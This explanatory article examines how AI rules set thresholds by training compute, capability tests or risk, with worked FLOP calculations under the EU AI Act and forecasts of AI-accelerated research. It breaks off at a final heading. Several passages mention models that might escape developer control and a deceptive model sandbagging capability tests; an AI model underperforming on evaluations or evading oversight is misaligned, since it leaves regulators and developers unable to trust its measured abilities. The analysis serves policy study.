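# Regulating AI by cumulative compute or near-term capability rather than ultimate capability limits

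## What a threshold does in AI regulation

Governments and AI companies reserve their strictest safety duties for the few models that might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or acquire a biological weapon, or that might escape their developers' control. A rule needs a threshold to single out those models, meaning a value of some measure above which the rule applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Other rules base the threshold on what a model can do in tests. A more ambitious idea is to base it on how capable AI could ultimately become. The choice of measure determines which developers a rule covers, and how early.

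### How developers build and run a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training finds good values for these parameters. A computer gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Most of this work happens in pre-training, one long run on a broad mass of data. Post-training then fits the model for use through shorter rounds of training on selected examples or human ratings. The computation that produces the model's answers once it is in service is called inference.

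A single inference uses far less computation than training the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and uses about 3 × 10^11 for one inference, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). At that rate, a trillion inferences would match the training, and with hundreds of millions of users the total for inference can exceed it. Developers have also found that they can get better results from a finished model by using more computation each time it runs, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as widespread.

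The unit in all these figures is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A total in FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's speed to the speed of the car. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an Nvidia AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or a little over 1,000 for a year. In practice it would take more, because chips seldom run at their top speed.

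A legal threshold in FLOP applies to a trained model, while one in FLOP/s applies to a computing cluster, whatever its owner uses it for. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included both kinds.

Regulators took an interest in training compute, the total number of operations spent on training, because of a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. As compute rises, and data and parameters with it, the model's loss falls along a smooth curve. Loss is a measure of error: how far off the model's predictions are, usually on data that it did not meet in training. The curve is a power law, which in its simplest form reads

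L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same proportion; if b were 0.05, by about 11 per cent each time. The fit can be very good. OpenAI predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model accurately from a curve that it had fitted to smaller ones.

But this scaling law describes average error over a large body of text, which does not reliably predict the specific abilities that concern regulators, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data on attempts to predict task scores from loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Scoring causes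 some of the difficulty, because a mathematics answer is marked either right or wrong, so steady underlying improvement can look like a sudden leap. Better scoring helps but does not solve the problem, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) described reliable prediction of task performance as still an open challenge at the start of 2026.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which models with the same loss had the same abilities, even when their sizes and designs differed, as long as they had the same pre-training data. Regulators can't rely on that condition because rival companies train on different data. Two models with equal compute, or even equal loss, may therefore differ in what they can do. Compute is a fair guide to a model's general standing but a poor one to any particular skill.

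### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds into three kinds according to what they measure.

A compute threshold is a number of training operations. Developers know at least roughly how many operations a run will use before it begins, because they can calculate it from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and a company about to spend millions of dollars on a run has good reason to do so. However, compute measures risk only indirectly. It is loosely correlated with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

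A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as giving instructions that would help someone acquire a biological weapon. Developers test the model for this ability with capability evaluations, which they can run only during or after training. Capabilities are more closely related to harm than compute is, but harm also depends heavily on how many malicious people can use the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies with such thresholds.

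A risk threshold sets a maximum acceptable probability and severity of harm. US aviation regulators, for example, hold that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI version might state that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are in principle the best basis for decisions because they are defined in terms of the harm people fear. But AI risk is hard to estimate, because there is little history to draw on and a vast number of ways things could go wrong. The researchers therefore give risk thresholds a supporting role for now. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the estimated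 risk exceeds the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly acts on.

### Triggers and caps

A threshold can serve as a trigger or a cap, whatever it measures. Crossing a trigger starts duties such as notification or testing. A cap is a limit that a developer may not pass, or may pass only with permission.

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold as a trigger. An online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates, but exceeding that number is legal. The compute threshold in the AI Act works the same way. UK nuclear regulation, by contrast, uses one measure for both a cap and a trigger: the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, so that figure is a cap. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, the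 operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the lower figure acts as a trigger.

A measure used to cap AI models needs to be more accurate than one that only triggers a notice and some tests. A developer whose harmless model is wrongly caught by a trigger loses some time and money, but a harmless model wrongly caught by a cap may never become available. Heim and Koessler therefore pair crude measures with duties that are less expensive and easier to reverse, and keep the more expensive and final duties for better measures. Koessler and colleagues go further and hold that compute should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. They do allow capability thresholds to set those conditions, so that a company may proceed if its model lacks the dangerous ability or if adequate safeguards are in place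 for a model that has it.

In much of the debate over compute thresholds, people conflate using them to trigger scrutiny with using them as caps. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk well. Heim and Koessler concede much of this but reply that she neglects what the thresholds are for. Their argument is stronger than hers for triggers, because a rough measure can be good enough for deciding whom to question. Her objection still fully applies to a ban at the same number. Her further point, that a fixed number may soon go out of date, applies to both triggers and caps.

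### Two ways to be wrong

Rule-makers use a threshold because they cannot directly measure what they care about, and any stand-in will sometimes be wrong. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, describes the resulting errors using terms from the legal theorist Schauer. An overinclusive rule covers cases that its purpose does not require, and an underinclusive rule omits cases that its purpose does require. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is both, because it catches a careful driver at 60 on an empty road and misses a reckless one at 50 in fog. Schauer argues that "Speed Limit 55" may still be a better rule than "drive safely", because drivers and police can both tell what it requires.

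The errors can still be serious. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a system that put missiles on an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a full orbit, which the agreement's wording allowed. The two countries closed this loophole only in 1979.

An overinclusive AI threshold requires safety paperwork for harmless models, while an underinclusive one leaves dangerous models that no regulator examines. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Overinclusion also draws more political pressure, because companies with needless duties will complain, while a dangerous model below the threshold may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Lawmakers can reduce both errors with exceptions. Under the AI Act, a developer above the threshold may show that its model poses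 no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold that does. Reducing both errors further requires a better measure.

### What makes a good measure

Heim and Koessler judge a measure by six properties. It should track risk, be easy to take, and be available before training and release, while there is still time to act on it. Outsiders should be able to verify it, preferably without seeing trade secrets, and developers should find it hard to evade. It should also rise with the cost of building a model, so that small firms and universities avoid the duties.

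Heim and Koessler apply these tests to compute and to capability evaluations. The last column below extends the tests, by inference, to estimates of an ultimate capability limit, the highest level of ability that AI, or a given way of building it, could reach.

| Test | Training compute | Capability tests | Estimates of ultimate capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Roughly | Better, still imperfectly | Barely: one figure covers many different models |
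| Easy to measure | Yes | No | No: there is nothing yet to measure |
| Known early | Yes, before training | No, only during or after training | A guess is available early, a result is not |
| Verifiable from outside | Yes, largely from computing records | With difficulty | No |
| Hard to evade | Mostly | No | Unclear: depends on whose estimate counts |
| Spares small developers | Yes | Mostly | No: takes no account of spending |

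A compute threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff. The threshold is also mostly hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same training method gets a weaker model. But Pistillo and colleagues note that companies might find creative ways to count compute, and that commentators have warned of developers combining several models that each fall below the threshold.

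Capability tests are easier to evade. A company can choose which tests to run, or build a model that scores badly but keeps the ability being tested. A deceptive model might also underperform of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes how companies now organise development pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits, and argues that measures degrade under this kind of pressure. Companies have a commercial reason to raise scores and a regulatory reason to lower them, and both make the scores less reliable as a measure of what a model can do.

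Heim and Koessler regard even forecasts of particular models' future capabilities as highly unreliable, given how widely forecasters disagree. Forecasts of AI's ultimate capability limits rest on less evidence.

Compute does well in the table, but counting the rows overstates its merits, because five of the six tests concern how practical a measure is to use and only the first concerns danger. A measure that failed the first test would be worthless, however practical it was. Heim and Koessler call the link to risk the most important property of compute and perhaps the most controversial. Because of that weakness, they propose using compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then using capability tests to help decide which safeguards those models need.

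## Whether rules can rest on ultimate capability limits

Nobody knows how capable AI could ultimately become, and regulators have to make decisions about particular models in the meantime. Knowing the limit would help them write laws. Light rules could stay in force for decades if AI were going to level off at the ability of a competent office worker, whereas a government might want to forbid some development altogether if AI were going to outdo every human expert at everything. Legislators would also not have to rewrite compute figures and test scores every few years.

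### The argument from the absence of a stable equilibrium

A stable equilibrium is a state to which something returns after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. AI capability has no known state of this kind, which gives rise to an argument against tying rules to its ultimate limit:

1. AI capability has no known level at which it comes to rest. Spending, chips and methods all keep moving, and AI now helps to improve AI.
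2. Nobody can observe an ultimate limit at the time when a regulator has to decide.
3. A regulator can enforce a rule only by finding out whether its condition holds.
4. A rule tied to an ultimate limit therefore binds too late, or never.

These premises come from different people, not all of whom would accept the conclusion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, thinks progress may pause, but that cheaper computing and better algorithms would probably revive it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, likewise writes that even a hard cap on capabilities "will not last forever". Caputo also warns against heavy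 regulation built on technical assumptions that can change, and Leicht wants policymakers to rely less on predictions of progress.

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre calls for governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He wants the definition of anything prohibited to be as crisp as possible, and verification and enforcement to be practical.

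There may well be a limit to how far AI can improve. The argument only requires that regulators can't find out where that limit lies before they have to act.

### How fast capability is moving

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tracks progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models master each new test so quickly that no single test yields a long trend. METR therefore combined several, from software tasks that take a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

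Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR estimated about three hours at 80 per cent for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the futurist Ramez Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). METR changed its set of tasks between the two results, so the comparison is rough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) looked at the whole trend in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They had previously thought that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now put it at 4 months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year, and Lifland at 4.5.

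The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR used in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

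Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Still, all of these figures are above 1, and even a figure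 of 1 would mean that progress had continued at its old rate.

AI companies' revenue and the supply of chips are also growing. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

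### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Some people go further and expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for continued progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI capabilities would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In their basic model, algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration if

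s + p × q > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms are 1 per cent more efficient. In other industries s is usually below 1, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The variable p is the percentage change in that speed when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, and q is the percentage gain in capability from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Multiplying p by q gives the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI.

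Using a fuller version of the model, the researchers calculated that AI progress would become self-sustaining in its acceleration only if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents was 9 per cent. They concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way in September 2026, but that the effect was growing and could pass the threshold in the near future.

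Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the earlier estimate's figures of 9 and 15 imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Such a wide gap suggests that neither estimate is precise. Naam also points to OpenAI's records of real research work, in which the company's models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. They were therefore a long way from running research projects that last for months.

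These findings are good reasons to doubt an imminent explosion, but they don't identify a level at which progress would stop. If the sum in the model stayed at 0.5, well below what an acceleration requires, efficiency would rise roughly with the square of time. Its percentage growth rate would keep falling, but it would never reach a ceiling. Capability could still have a ceiling, as Cunningham and colleagues allow, but their model gives no way to locate it.

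### Candidate limits

The firmest limit comes from physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Nvidia's A100 chip, running at top speed on 400 watts, uses about 1.3 × 10^−12 joules per operation, more than 400 million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, but even if it erased several thousand, efficiency could still improve around 100,000-fold. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle go further. A law could set a maximum number of operations per joule based on this limit, but no developer would come near it for a long time, and it would describe the machine's energy use rather than the model's abilities.

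Shortages could stop progress much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues consider shortages of human researchers for the work that AI cannot do, of compute for experiments or training, and of good data. Limited power and capital could also hold back the growth of compute. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, Infobae reports, but its researchers changed their understanding of the question several times and had no confidence in their answer. If AI brings in more money, companies can ease some shortages by buying more chips and collecting more data.

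A rule based on a quantity of electricity or a number of chips would rest on a present measure, much as a compute threshold does, because officials can count those inputs today. So would a rule based on the amount of available data. Caputo cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, for the world's stock of text, while leading models in early 2025 seemed to use around 15 trillion. Even an exact count would not show how capable a model could become, since developers can also train on text that other models generate.

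Caputo's own candidate for such a limit is the "pretraining frontier", the highest level of capability developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone with the resources available. He wrote when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and the best models had clustered around the level of GPT-4 for some time. But the frontier was at most a limit on pre-training, and companies were already turning to "reasoning" models, which use more computation on each answer. Capabilities kept rising, so a law that treated the GPT-4 level as a lasting ceiling, defined by a set of test scores, would have set the ceiling too low.

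Engineers can calculate a few ceilings exactly. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a low-level program uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, nobody can improve it by more than a factor of two. But other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude, and a legislator would need a ceiling for the whole system.

### What forecasters expect

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but said he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

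Others expect AI to advance more slowly. Naam expects rapid progress but no sudden explosion soon. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

Individual forecasters have also changed their estimates substantially within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario their group had published. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then published its study of Anthropic, and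 Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's findings were right.

In the same month, Naam drew nearly the opposite lesson from OpenAI's records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle had grown far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

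These forecasts are all about when AI will reach some milestone. None gives a maximum capability level that could be written into a statute, and the milestones are hard to tie to a measurement. For example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what METR time horizon would correspond to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

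### The case for prohibiting superintelligence itself

Supporters of a ban can instead argue that because nobody knows where AI will stop, it would be reckless to wait and see whether it passes a point at which people lose control for good. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that people can rarely undo the spread of a capability once a system is in use. He thinks even an unreleased system is dangerous, because a company that has spent a great deal to build it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. He therefore objects to building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is too dangerous.

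The case gets stronger if capabilities can jump. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (September 2025) reports estimates that automated research could make progress 2 to 20 times faster. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible. These are guesses about something that has never happened. Still, in a survey cited in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk.

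A regulator who watches only the next step might then act too late. A dangerous model already exists by the time its test results come in. The most capable models may also be ones the public has never seen. The Indian Express reports that METR described three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. Companies can also set their own warning thresholds too high. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

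Aguirre accepts that officials enforcing a ban still need something they can measure now. His ban targets superintelligence, but the legal limits he proposes are on compute: a cap on the operations that go into a model, starting at 10^27, and another on the speed at which it runs. He concedes that better algorithms might require a lower cap or make the amount of compute largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on risk or capability instead.

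In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubts that governments could enforce any such limit worldwide. He argues that inspectors can find a nuclear programme's enrichment plants and radioactive materials, whereas a data centre training a language model looks from outside much like one forecasting the weather. He would rather have governments require transparency and strengthen their defences. However, his example of a rented cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters is far smaller than the huge, expensive runs that worry Aguirre, which depend on scarce chips from a handful of companies. Koonin's objection is therefore stronger against a low limit than a high one, and will become stronger as hardware gets cheaper.

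A supporter of the ban could also point out a gap in the original argument. A rule with an unobservable condition binds too late only if the regulator has to prove that a developer has met it. A legislature could reverse the burden of proof and forbid development unless the developer can show that its system will not become superintelligent. The rule would then bind immediately, but it would bind everyone, including a university group with a tiny model, because nobody could prove this with certainty. To excuse harmless projects, legislators would again need a criterion that people can observe. Aguirre's own plan would spare developers the strictest liability if they could show that a system used little compute or was weak, narrow or passive.

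So a legislature can make the prevention of superintelligence the purpose of a law, but it needs something measurable to trigger the law's duties. One possible trigger is evidence of the process that might lead to a jump. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that the company told investors in late 2026 that it might imminently meet this threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it already had. The disagreement shows how open to dispute such a threshold is, even when an outside group has seen a company's internal data. It should still give earlier warning than a test for superintelligence would.

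Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and wrote *Iron Makes Iron* in a personal capacity, supports narrower laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. He fears that general alarm about AI improving AI would lead governments to treat an old and useful research practice as dangerous in itself.

### When progress stalls

A law that legislators justify by predicted growth in AI capability is vulnerable if that growth stalls. Leicht warned in 2024 that a plateau could make policymakers complacent, strengthen industry's case for removing safeguards, and discredit the people who had predicted rising risks. He compared this to the boy who cried wolf. The danger might then return quickly, because chips would have kept getting cheaper during the plateau and businesses would be ready to adopt a new kind of AI at once.

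AI progress has continued since Leicht wrote. He also worried that AI companies were not making enough money to keep investors interested, and their revenue has since grown enormously, though that doesn't mean they are profitable. His concern about credibility still stands. If governments pass emergency laws because forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and 2027 passes without one, opponents will say the laws were a mistake, even if the models already in use can do serious harm. Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 very seriously, makes a similar point about planning. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

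A plateau's effect on rules would depend on its cause. If AI progress stalled altogether, Caputo expects existing rules to remain effective, since there would be few new frontiers to govern. If only pre-training stalled, the leading companies might need fewer of the chips suited to pre-training, and many more developers could afford to reach the same level. Regulators would then have more developers to watch and less idea where the next advance would come from.

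Legislators can make a threshold less vulnerable to failed forecasts by justifying it with what models above it can already do. Leicht proposes giving regulators the staff, access and tools to follow the field, which would be useful whether progress speeds up or stops.

### Compute or capability

If capability has no known limit, regulators do better with measures they can observe now and revise later. Training compute and capability tests both qualify, but recent evidence shows a weakness in each. If METR is right about the acceleration at Anthropic, a regulator who tracked only compute would have missed it.

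Tests can mislead as well. By Epoch's rule of thumb, five points on its index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam used this to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours at 80 per cent success. On the company's real research tasks, the figure in July 2026 was about 15 minutes. Both figures could be right, because the two sets of tasks differ. But under a law with a capability threshold of one hour of unaided work, OpenAI would have exceeded the threshold by the first figure and fallen well below it by the second.

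## Counting the compute used to train a model

A compute threshold works only if different people counting the operations used to train the same model reach roughly the same total. Developers estimate this total by simple multiplication, based on either the chips they used or the size of the model and its training data. Deciding which computations to count is harder, because a modern model may have learned from text that other models wrote, or may combine parts of several earlier models.

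### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer states for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the chips reach on average. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

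An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains a worked example. A language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Chip-hours already combine the number of chips with the time, so with an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent the calculation is

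370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 20 per cent, the same chip-hours would amount to only 2.6 × 10^23. Peak speed can also cause mistakes, because a chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer who looks up the wrong speed could double or halve the total.

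Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Suppose an outsider knew only this, and that large training runs usually last two to four months. Two months at 20 per cent utilisation would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and four months at 60 per cent would give 1.0 × 10^26. Even the lower figure is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the outsider could tell that the rule applied. For a model nearer the threshold, the range would be too wide to tell, and the outsider would need the company's records of chip-hours and utilisation.

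The hardware method counts everything the chips did, including training with techniques invented after the rule was written. For the same reason, it can't easily separate two jobs that share a chip. It also misses work done on other companies' chips, such as when a developer pays to use a rival's model over the internet.

### Counting from the model

The parameter method needs no information about chips:

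training compute = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on, counting each repeat. One model in the Commission's annex was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to improve the prediction, takes about four: two to trace the error back through the model and two to calculate how the parameter should change. If a developer freezes some parameters so that they no longer change, the computer skips the last two operations for them and performs four instead of six.

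Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The short formula leaves out some of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more compute per token as texts get longer. Llama trained mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of its training on texts of 131,000. Erben and colleagues included attention in a detailed count and got 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the short formula was only about 6 per cent too low. The error would be larger for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

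N should include only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters in total but only 35 billion active. If such a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen here for illustration, the correct total would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Someone who mistakenly counted all the parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 18 times the threshold.

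BitNet models store each parameter in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, because the operations use about 38 times less energy. But energy use doesn't measure the number of operations, and both they and the Commission otherwise want every operation to count equally, regardless of numerical precision. Using 0.16 would let a developer report a total about 38 times lower for roughly the same number of operations.

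### When the methods disagree

At 40 per cent utilisation, Meta's 16,384 chips would have needed about 68 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that the formula gives for Llama. That is a normal length for a large training run, so the two methods are consistent in this case.

Different methods of estimating a model's training compute often give different results. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that the methods usually agreed and differed by at most a factor of two. Because the gap varied so much among the 23 models, a factor of two is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a guaranteed maximum.

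Such a gap does not matter for a model at 10^26 FLOP, which is well over the EU threshold of 10^25 by either method. But if the parameter method gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for another model and the hardware method gives twice as much, 1.44 × 10^25, the law applies only under the hardware method.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would compare the average with the threshold. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two estimates, but the annex uses the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. A law that uses an average has to specify which one, because the choice can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. For this model, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, just under it.

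The Commission instead lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. This is less work than reporting two estimates, but a model reported as below the threshold may in fact be above it. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may, within the permitted error, have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

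### Deciding what belongs in the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, describes this as the computation used across all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model has produced.

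Erben and colleagues propose a test for which computations to count. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that is specific to the model and depends on the state the model has reached. The test excludes all other computation. The researchers prefer a general test to a list of techniques because developers would soon invent techniques that the list did not cover.

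They demonstrate the test on AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go entirely through games against itself. For each move, the program searched through continuations to find a better move than its first guess, then trained on the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training only about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. The search counts under the test because the positions it produced suited the program's current level of play and would have been much less useful for training another model. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not apply to it, but developers now use similar self-improvement techniques on language models.

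The test gives a less obvious answer for Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. AllenAI showed the model pairs of answers, one better than the other, and trained it to prefer the better one. The method compares the model under training with a frozen copy of its earlier self. Most of the training material could be reused for other models, so the cost of producing it doesn't count. The frozen copy's calculations do, because they are useful only for this model. They add two operations per parameter to the usual six, and the whole stage comes to

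8 × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The original model took about 80,000 times as much compute. To spare developers from tracking such small amounts, Erben and colleagues would exempt them from keeping detailed records of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks. This allowance is generous, since they estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which improved the model's reasoning, and a slightly smaller share could have gone without detailed records.

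### The Commission's counting rules

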